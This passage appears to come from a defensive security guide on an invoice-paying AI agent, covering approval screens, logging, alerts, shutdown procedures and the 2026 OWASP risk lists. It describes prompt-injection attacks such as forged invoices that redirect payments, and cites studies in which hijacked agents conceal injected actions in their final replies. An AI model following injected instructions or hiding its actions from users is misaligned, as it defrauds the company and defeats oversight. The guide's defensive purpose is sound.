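A company that adopts SPILLWAY has to declare which fields in each new tool identify a recipient or an account. It also has to watch what the text cleaning removes. One rule deletes any statement that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number, before the model reads the document. This would remove the request from a forged Northfield invoice, but also a genuine notice that Northfield had changed banks. The company would need another way to get such notices to an employee, or it would keep paying into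 Northfield's old account.

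## Human approval, logging and response

Narrow permissions keep the invoice agent from paying a stranger, but fixed rules cannot settle every case. If Northfield Paper appears to have changed banks, an employee has to check whether it has. Employees miss many dangerous requests, so the company also needs a record of the agent's actions and a way to stop the agent.

### Which actions need a person

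An approval step pauses the agent until an employee accepts or rejects an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and passes the rest to a person.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What a mistake could cost | Who decides |
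|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the supplier concerned | Nothing changes | Little | Software allows it |
| Pay a matched invoice to the account on file | Until the money leaves | An early or late payment | Software allows it |
| Pay a very large or unmatched invoice | Until the money leaves | The whole amount | An employee |
| Add a new payee | Until the first payment | Every payment to that payee | Two employees |
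| Change a supplier's bank details | Until the next payment | Every later payment to that supplier | Two employees |
| Let the agent edit the supplier file itself | Only if someone notices | Payments to any supplier | Software blocks it |

The approval limit for payments should apply to a supplier's total over a period as well as to single invoices. Otherwise, several smaller payments could add up to a large one that nobody approved.

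### What the approver should see

An approver who sees only the agent's summary may be reading text that a hostile document has shaped. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* gives an OWASP example in which an agent reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The finance manager trusts the explanation and approves the payment. The records then show a human decision, which makes the hijack harder to find.

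*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient and file name look right, but only the file's history shows the problem.

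Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
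| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better evidence more than halved harmful approvals, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Accounts staff may do worse, because they rarely see harmful requests and have less reason to expect one.

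For a change to Northfield's bank details, the screen could show:

| Item | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Old and new account numbers | The supplier file and the exact change awaiting approval |
| The request and the sender's full address | The original email, not the agent's summary |
| Payments that would go to the new account | The payment queue |
| Northfield's phone number, and when it last changed | The supplier file |
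| Missing evidence, such as "nobody has phoned the supplier" | The approval record |

The company can show the agent's explanation below this evidence, labelled as the agent's, or leave it out. Approval should cover only the values on the screen. If the account number changes afterwards, the software should require a new approval.

### Payment controls that accounts departments already use

The original email may be a convincing forgery, so the approver also needs evidence from outside it. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026), written for finance staff in Britain's National Health Service, recommends checking every request to change bank details with the supplier, using contact details already on file. Staff should also check that nobody has recently changed those contact details, since fraudsters sometimes change the phone number first. The invoice agent therefore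 shouldn't be able to edit either contact details or bank details.

For riskier changes, the NHS Counter Fraud Authority suggests getting a form signed by the supplier's finance director and asking the supplier for the dates and amounts of its last three transactions. It also recommends Confirmation of Payee, a bank service that compares the name on an account with the intended payee. Unlike an IBAN checksum, this gives some evidence about who owns the account.

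Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. An agent and an employee provide little separation if the employee relies on the agent's report. One employee should therefore phone Northfield, and a second should authorise the change. NHS National Services Scotland's *Short fraud guides* advise line managers to check both the paperwork and the steps a colleague took to verify the request. The second approver would therefore check who made the call, which number they used and who answered.

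### How closely people read approval requests

People who see many similar approval requests stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably routine, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

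The testers had less to lose than an employee working on real systems. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the coding agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may review a request more carefully when it gives them something substantial to judge, which is a reason to send accounts staff fewer requests with better evidence.

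Poor approval prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

### What approval costs in staff time

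Suppose the company pays 20,000 invoices a month and staff time costs €40 an hour. The 33 seconds below comes from Hossain and colleagues' fourth screen, and the other figures are assumptions. The 15 minutes includes the phone call and the second approver's time.

| What staff approve | Requests a month | Time each | Hours a month | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 20,000 | 33 seconds | 183 | €88,000 |
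| Only new payees and changed bank details | 100 | 15 minutes | 25 | €12,000 |
| Only large or unmatched payments | 400 | 2 minutes | 13 | €6,400 |

Approving every payment would mean reviewing over 900 requests each working day, which would take more than one full-time employee. At that volume, approval fatigue would probably remove much of the benefit. Approving only the two narrower groups would cost €18,400 a year in total and produce about 24 requests a day.

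For comparison, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, which is fraud carried out through hacked or imitated email accounts, and puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint. At an assumed €0.85 to the dollar, that is €102,000, so the narrower approvals would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every five and a half years. If they caught only half of the attempts, the company would have to face one about every 2.8 years to break even. A few very large frauds may raise the average loss, and a small company with small invoices has less to lose.

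### Whether users notice a hijack

A company might hope that employees would notice if an agent they were using had been hijacked. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people who used compromised agents for realistic tasks, including choosing between job candidates when one CV contained a hidden instruction. Afterwards, participants answered neutral questions about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

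With a single warning at the start, 8.6% of people noticed something. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. The share who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% for an email assistant. An alert about a payment is therefore more useful if it includes the supplier's record and phone number.

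The agent's closing message may not reveal a successful injection either. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee measured how often it did. They ran 949 combinations of user task and attack on AgentDojo, with four older models, and tested five defences. A language model judged whether each final reply disclosed the injected action, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against human ones.

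These are the results with no defence, as shares of all runs, for the existing attack that most often stayed hidden and for a new attack designed to do so:

| Model | Existing attack succeeded | Succeeded and stayed hidden | New attack succeeded | Succeeded and stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
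| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

On every model, the agent's final reply concealed at least half of the existing attack's successes. Defences generally lowered attack success rates but did not make the remaining successes visible. On Gemini, checking each tool call against the user's request cut the new attack's success rate to 20.2%, but 17.9% of runs still ended in a hidden success. The success rates are weak evidence about the newest models, and the study did not cover agents that show users their intermediate steps. The results show why a company should look for hijacks in the record of tool calls rather than in the agent's own account of its work.

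### What to log

David C advises companies to consider logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. OWASP's monitoring guidance adds the identity behind each call, the decision of any policy check and whether a person approved the action. For the payment to Northfield, the log could contain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The original email and PDF, and the extracted text that the model received |
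| Source | The sender's address, the message number and the time of arrival |
| Tool call | The tool's name, supplier number, invoice number, amount, date and credential used |
| Policy decision | Whether the software allowed the call, and under which rule |
| Approval | "Automatic", or the approver's name, the time and the values on the screen |
| Versions | The model, system prompt and tool descriptions in use |

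The log should include the text extracted from a PDF, because the PDF may look harmless on screen. One session number should link the log's entries, so that staff can trace a payment back to the email that prompted it. If the agent saves notes, the log should record each note's source.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. OWASP also recommends making the log tamper-evident, so that investigators can tell whether anyone has altered it. In one method, the software computes a hash of each event's input, output and settings. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes. The software signs the hash, and an independent service adds the time so that the holder of the signing key cannot backdate an entry.

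Companies can log the model's written reasoning too, but OWASP warns that this is also model output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Full logs will also contain bank details and the contents of CVs, so companies have to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Which signals deserve an alert

Attackers often need several attempts to get an injection right, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. For the invoice agent, these events deserve an alert:

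- The software refuses a call, especially one to change bank details or pay an unregistered account.
- The agent departs from its usual sequence, for instance by emailing someone before it has looked up the supplier.
- One session comes close to its limit on payments or messages.
- A supplier's contact details change shortly before its bank details.
- A supplier that has been inactive for months gets a new bank account.

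Alerting on refused attempts to change bank details should cause fewer false alarms than a text filter, because the agent has no reason to make that call in normal work. However, an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the tool may succeed without triggering a refusal. An invoice with a false amount may also produce a normal sequence of calls.

Staff can tire of alerts just as they tire of approval requests. OWASP recommends sorting alerts by severity, with automatic containment for critical ones, immediate human review for serious ones and a queue for the rest. Stopping the invoice agent by mistake usually does little harm, because a supplier with 30-day terms can wait a few hours.

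### How to stop the agent

An employee who types "stop" into the agent's chat box only adds another instruction to the context window, and a hijacked model may ignore it. OWASP therefore advises companies to stop agents through the surrounding systems, without relying on the agent's cooperation. For the invoice agent, the response could go as follows:

1. Staff revoke the agent's credentials in the payment, email and supplier systems, so those systems refuse its calls whatever the model writes.
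2. They freeze the payments it has already scheduled. The payment software would otherwise send them on their due dates, even with the agent switched off.
3. They save the logs, the agent's memory and the contents of its context window, and suspend any automatic deletion.
4. They find the hostile text and remove working copies of it from the inbox, shared files and saved notes. They also compare recent supplier changes with the records of confirmed phone calls.
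5. They restore a known-good configuration and test the agent before giving it new credentials.

The company should rehearse the first step, because some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after staff revoke the credential that produced them. If money has already left the account, staff should contact the bank at once. In the United States, the FBI asks victims to report the fraud as soon as possible, whatever the amount, because it may be able to help freeze the funds. Staff should also search the logs for the same text in other documents, since the attacker may have sent more than one invoice.

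## The OWASP categories applied to an invoice agent

After an incident, an auditor or customer may ask which of OWASP's ten risks it falls under. A hijacked payment usually falls under several. The list's order is only a rough guide to what is likely to go wrong in an accounts department, because most of the ranking comes from a vote.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

OWASP based earlier editions of the Top 10 on practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project built classifiers to sort the records and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about one in seven, were left out.

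The vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incident data one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners, but they did want an entry to move when the data differed greatly from the vote. Misinformation had the largest gap, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

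Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote, but incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten. A weighted average of the two rankings could not have kept it first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked second in both and would average 2.0. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead of ranks, which would let a wide lead in the vote make up for a low incident count.

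### Why the incident data contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

Newer models resist injection much better than older ones. But if attackers were trying often, companies with weak defences should still have had many incidents. Nasr and colleagues also found that many defences were weaker than they looked. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Good defences could still explain the low number of incidents if they work mainly by limiting what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

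A simpler explanation is that few criminals have tried, which would fit the small number of cases Sublime Security's staff saw in spring 2026.

The databases may also miss attacks that did happen. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, which is why EchoLeak has a public record. An invoice agent that a company built for its own use would not normally appear in one. If the agent paid a thief, the company might report the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, or not report it at all.

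A recorded injection may still count towards another category. Excessive Agency covers damage by a misbehaving model, whatever the cause, so a report that an agent deleted files could go there without anyone asking what the agent had read. EchoLeak could count as Prompt Injection because of its method or as Sensitive Information Disclosure because of its result. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, says that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the data measure what has caused harm.

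Rare attacks and incomplete records explain the low count at least as well as strong defences do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of both failed and successful attacks, with each incident's cause listed separately from its harm.

### The ten entries in the invoice agent

The table applies each entry to the simplest version of the agent, which has five tools and acts without human approval.

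| Entry | Part affected | What could go wrong | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Context window | Text in an invoice makes the model request a change of bank details | Limits on what the agent can do after reading outside text |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Outgoing email and logs | One supplier receives another's prices | Fixed email templates and restricted access to logs |
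| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Tools and credentials | The agent overwrites the account on file | Removal of the tool, with changes left to employees |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | The model and other outside components | A downloaded model is not the one its developer released | A signature or hash check before installation |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Training examples | Fraudulent invoices marked "approved" teach the model to pass similar ones | Review of the examples, and payment checks outside the model |
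| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | The agent's loop | The model rereads a huge attachment at every step | Caps on tokens, steps and spending |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Extracted values and saved notes | The model misreads an amount and the software pays it | Comparison with the order and delivery record |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | System prompt and tool descriptions | An outsider learns the limit for automatic payment | Limits enforced in software, and no passwords in the prompt |
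| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Document search, if the agent has one | A search returns another supplier's contract | Lookup by supplier number, and a permission check on each result |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Software that receives the model's output | A database runs part of a supplier's name as a command | Parameterised queries and schema validation |

Respan, which sells security tests for agents, advises companies to name the feature that exposes the agent to each category. The example agent looks up suppliers by name or number and has no search by meaning, so LLM09:2026 does not apply until the company adds one. If no feature matches a category, that category may be out of scope, or the company may have overlooked part of the system.

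### Prompt Injection

OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include accidental cases. For example, Northfield Paper might send a corrected invoice with the line "please disregard our previous invoice", and the agent might then skip a different Northfield invoice that the company still owes.

The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and injected text that stays in an agent's memory. For the invoice agent, that includes words in a scanned stamp and a note saved a month earlier. Citadelo, a security-testing company, says input cleaning is still useful but is now a lower priority than limiting what a model can do after a successful injection.

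### Sensitive Information Disclosure

This entry covers confidential data that leaves through any unauthorised channel, including the model's final answer. Respan lists tool-call values, reasoning text, logs and embeddings as other channels. Even the length of a reply or the time it takes can reveal information.

The most exposed channel at the example company is the email tool, which lets the model choose both the recipient and the text. A hijacked agent could use it to send out supplier records. An agent that has not been hijacked can also disclose too much when it explains a decision. If it rejects a forged invoice and explains that the open order is for €1,840, it gives the sender a confidential figure.

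According to Citadelo, severity in the 2026 edition depends on what the recipient could learn, whether or not the text reads like ordinary language. A filter that searches outgoing mail for account numbers would miss a sentence saying that a rival charges €2 less per box. A fixed template with only an invoice number and a payment date leaves no room for that sentence.

Logs need the same care, especially if the company sends them to an outside monitoring service.

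### Excessive Agency

Excessive Agency means that an application lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. OWASP traces it to three root causes, and the example agent has all of them:

- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has a tool for changing bank details, although an employee could make those changes elsewhere.
- **Excessive permissions:** if the supplier lookup logs in with a credential that can also edit records, a tool meant for reading has the power to write.
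- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent can schedule an unmatched payment without anyone's approval.

OWASP also recommends running tools with the rights of the user who made the request. In an example from Citadelo, an email-summarising tool needs only to read the user's mail, so permission to send messages would be excessive. OWASP's advice is harder to apply to the invoice agent because an outside email starts its loop and no employee has made a request. The company could instead limit each session to one supplier and one order.

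Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, with the vote and the incident data in agreement. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking and told ReversingLabs that a system cannot repair its own security gaps without enough agency. Maccherone also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new on every run, so companies should invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them.

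That argument is weaker for payments than for software that can undo its mistakes, because the company may not recover its money after learning what went wrong. Payment controls also do not require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. A tool that pays only the account in a protected supplier file will not pay the thief's account, whatever the model does. Maccherone's doubts about adding more approval steps are better supported, because people in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved some harmful requests even with the best screen.

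### Improper Output Handling

Unchecked model output can run as part of a web page in a browser or become a command in a server program.

If the supplier lookup builds its database query by joining strings, an attacker can put SQL in the supplier name on an invoice. The model copies the name into the tool call, and the database runs part of it as SQL. This is ordinary SQL injection, and the lookup tool can prevent it by using a parameterised query for the name the model supplies, though no equivalent safeguard exists for the text the model reads.

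The 2026 entry also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in model output. If the page where staff review payments loads images linked in the agent's note, the image request can carry data to the server hosting the image. The page should display the note as plain text.

OWASP classes wrong output as Misinformation (LLM07:2026), separately from unsafe use of output. A made-up but well-formed account number therefore falls mainly under Misinformation, and schema validation will accept it. As Citadelo describes it, OWASP's remedy for false output is to separate the model's claim from the action and verify the claim before acting on it. Comparing a proposed payment with the order and delivery record does this.

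Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although its scope grew. Patel told ReversingLabs that other risks had become more urgent and that output handling was still not safe.

### Entries with less connection to injection

Supply Chain covers models, data and components from outside the company. One example is an adapter, a small file that changes how a larger model behaves. People share adapters online, and a tampered one could make the agent approve bad invoices even if they contain no hostile text. The documentation published with a model describes its origin but does not prove it, so Respan puts more weight on signatures and file hashes.

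Data and Model Poisoning is tampering with the data a system learns from or retrieves. A poisoned model may work normally until a particular trigger appears, so routine tests can miss the poisoning. This risk matters most to companies that train a model on their own past invoices. Someone who can add documents to a search index can also poison what the agent retrieves. If those documents contain instructions, the attack is also an injection.

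Vector and embedding weaknesses often involve no injected instructions. When the agent looks for a Northfield Paper contract, a search by meaning might return one from Northfield Packaging because the names are similar. It might also return a document that the requester has no right to see. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding, so a company should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the documents they came from.

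Unbounded Consumption covers uncontrolled use of a model, including attempts to copy it by querying it repeatedly. OWASP emphasises that an attacker can cause large costs while paying almost nothing. An agent normally reprocesses its whole context window at each step, so an ordinary 2,000-token invoice that stays there for five steps adds 10,000 input tokens. A 100,000-token attachment that stays for ten steps adds a million, or 100 times as many, before any discount for repeated text. A limit on the number of emails would count each as one email, which is why OWASP also recommends caps on tokens and spending. A loop caused by a programming mistake can cost as much as an attack.

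Misinformation can also occur without an attacker. A model might read €1,840 on a poor scan as €7,840 and pass the figure on without flagging it as uncertain. If the software that receives the figure doesn't check it, the company could overpay.

Hidden Context Exposure is more closely connected to injection, because an attacker may inject text to extract the agent's instructions, then use them to write a better attack. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the hidden context. If the system prompt sets a €500 limit for automatic payments, the payment software should enforce the limit on each supplier's total over a period, so someone who knows the figure gains little.

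### One hostile invoice under five entries

A forged Northfield invoice could move through the unprotected agent like this:

1. The model reads a hidden request and plans to change Northfield's bank details (LLM01:2026).
2. It calls a tool that the agent did not need to have (LLM03:2026).
3. The software accepts the false account number because its format is valid (LLM07:2026).
4. The agent emails the sender a confirmation that includes details of Northfield's open orders (LLM02:2026).
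5. The staff review page loads a picture from an address in the agent's note (LLM10:2026).

Removing the bank-details tool would stop the theft but leave the leaks in the last two steps. Blocking the hidden request would stop this attack, but a wrong account number from another source could still get through. An incident report should therefore list every OWASP entry that applies and identify the control that failed at each step. If it lists only one entry, staff who later search for prompt injection may not find the case.

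### Converting older numbers

An accounts team that has old audit findings can convert them with this table, based on a comparison by Respan:

| 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Closest 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning |
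| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 | LLM08 |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | None |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 | None |
| LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 | LLM09 Overreliance |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 | LLM04 Model Denial of Service, LLM10 Model Theft |

The 2023 entry LLM07, Insecure Plugin Design, has no single successor. Its subject matter is now split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

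A search-and-replace can corrupt the findings if the identifiers have no years. A script that applies the 2025-to-2026 changes in order, from LLM01 to LLM10, would turn a Supply Chain finding from LLM03 into LLM04, then LLM05, LLM10 and finally LLM06, the 2026 code for Unbounded Consumption. Replacing "LLM03:2025" with "LLM04:2026" avoids this because no later rule matches an identifier that ends in 2026.

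Findings from August 2026 need an extra check because OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, although the new edition was already available elsewhere on the site (Eric, 2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*).

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate list for agents on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. Its expert review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

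OWASP's LLM list covers systems where the model is a component, and its agentic list covers those where the model is an actor. A program that only summarises invoices for a clerk falls under the LLM list. The invoice agent needs both, as many real systems do. The lists overlap, since Excessive Agency is on the LLM list but mostly concerns agents. That entry and Unbounded Consumption both refer readers to the agentic list.

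The first three agentic entries fit the example closely:

| Agentic entry | In the invoice agent | Closest LLM entry |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A forged invoice changes the agent's aim from paying a bill to replacing an account number | LLM01:2026 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses its ordinary payment tool to pay a false amount | LLM03:2026 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A mail-sorting agent passes an outsider's request to an agent that can edit supplier records | LLM03:2026 |

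The agentic list is useful because it separates problems that Excessive Agency combines. In the ASI02 example, the agent may need the payment tool, so the company has to check the values in each call. In the ASI03 example, the second agent needs a record that the request came from outside the company, or it will treat the request as an internal instruction.

### The AI Exchange's seven layers

OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a separate project with 384 pages of guidance on AI security. According to its website, it helped shape ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. Its guidance on prompt injection arranges the defences in seven layers:

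| Layer | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Model alignment | The company chooses a model trained to resist commands in documents |
| 2. Prompt injection input and output handling | Software cleans and filters text going into and out of the model |
| 3. Human oversight | Employees approve new payees and bank changes |
| 4. Automated oversight | Software watches for unusual tool calls and can stop the agent |
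| 5. User-based least privilege | The agent has no more rights than the person it works for |
| 6. Intent-based least privilege | The agent has only the rights that paying an invoice requires |
| 7. Just-in-time authorisation | The agent receives permission for one payment, when the payment is due to be scheduled |

Each of the last three layers narrows the agent's access further. An accounts clerk may be allowed to pay any supplier, so an agent with the clerk's rights could still do a lot of damage. The sixth layer removes rights that invoice work does not need, such as editing the supplier file. With the seventh, the company might wait until the order and delivery checks pass, then issue a credential that lasts a few minutes and covers only one payment of €1,840 to Northfield.

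A second layer of defence adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If a filter misses 17.8% of attacks and the model follows 0.21% of those it reads, about 0.04% of attacks would succeed, but only if the two failures were independent. A request that looks like ordinary supplier correspondence may be more likely to get past both. The payment checks fail for different reasons, such as an error in the supplier file, so they add more protection than a second filter would.

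### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to extend OWASP's earlier guidance on risks, identity and testing towards runtime enforcement, or checking and restricting an agent's actions while it works. For the invoice agent, this could involve software that inspects each payment request and refuses any that break the company's rules.

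The announcement gives no results from tests of the standard. A company that adopts it would still have to write its own rules, because no general standard can specify which of the company's employees may change Northfield's bank details.

### What the lists do not provide

Neither OWASP Top 10 is a law, but a customer can make one a contractual requirement. Legal duties may also cover different risks. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Constantin (2026), in an article on the new list for The Next Web, says this duty is aimed at something other than excessive agency. An agent with too many permissions may be working as its owner configured it, with no product flaw to report.

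The lists are not certifications either. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither is a compliance framework, though companies can map both to frameworks such as NIST's and to obligations under the EU's AI Act. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its entries to nine outside frameworks. The AI Exchange advertises an AI security certification, but this is separate from the Top 10. A supplier that claims to be "OWASP compliant" needs to explain what was checked.

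The OWASP Top 10 lists risks, but it doesn't specify which attacks to run, how often to repeat them or what result is acceptable. OWASP publishes an AI Testing Guide and a red-teaming guide for that purpose. Respan advises testers to list as untested anything they could not reach. For example, someone who tests the invoice agent only by sending it emails cannot inspect the model's training data, so a clean result would not cover Data and Model Poisoning.

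Companies that sell AI security also help pay for OWASP's work. OWASP named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors in September 2026. WitnessAI's chief executive praised the Agent Control Standard in the same announcement, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. These interests are a reason to be cautious when a vendor cites the ranking to sell a product. They matter less for OWASP's main advice on Excessive Agency, because a company can remove the bank-details tool from its agent without buying anything.
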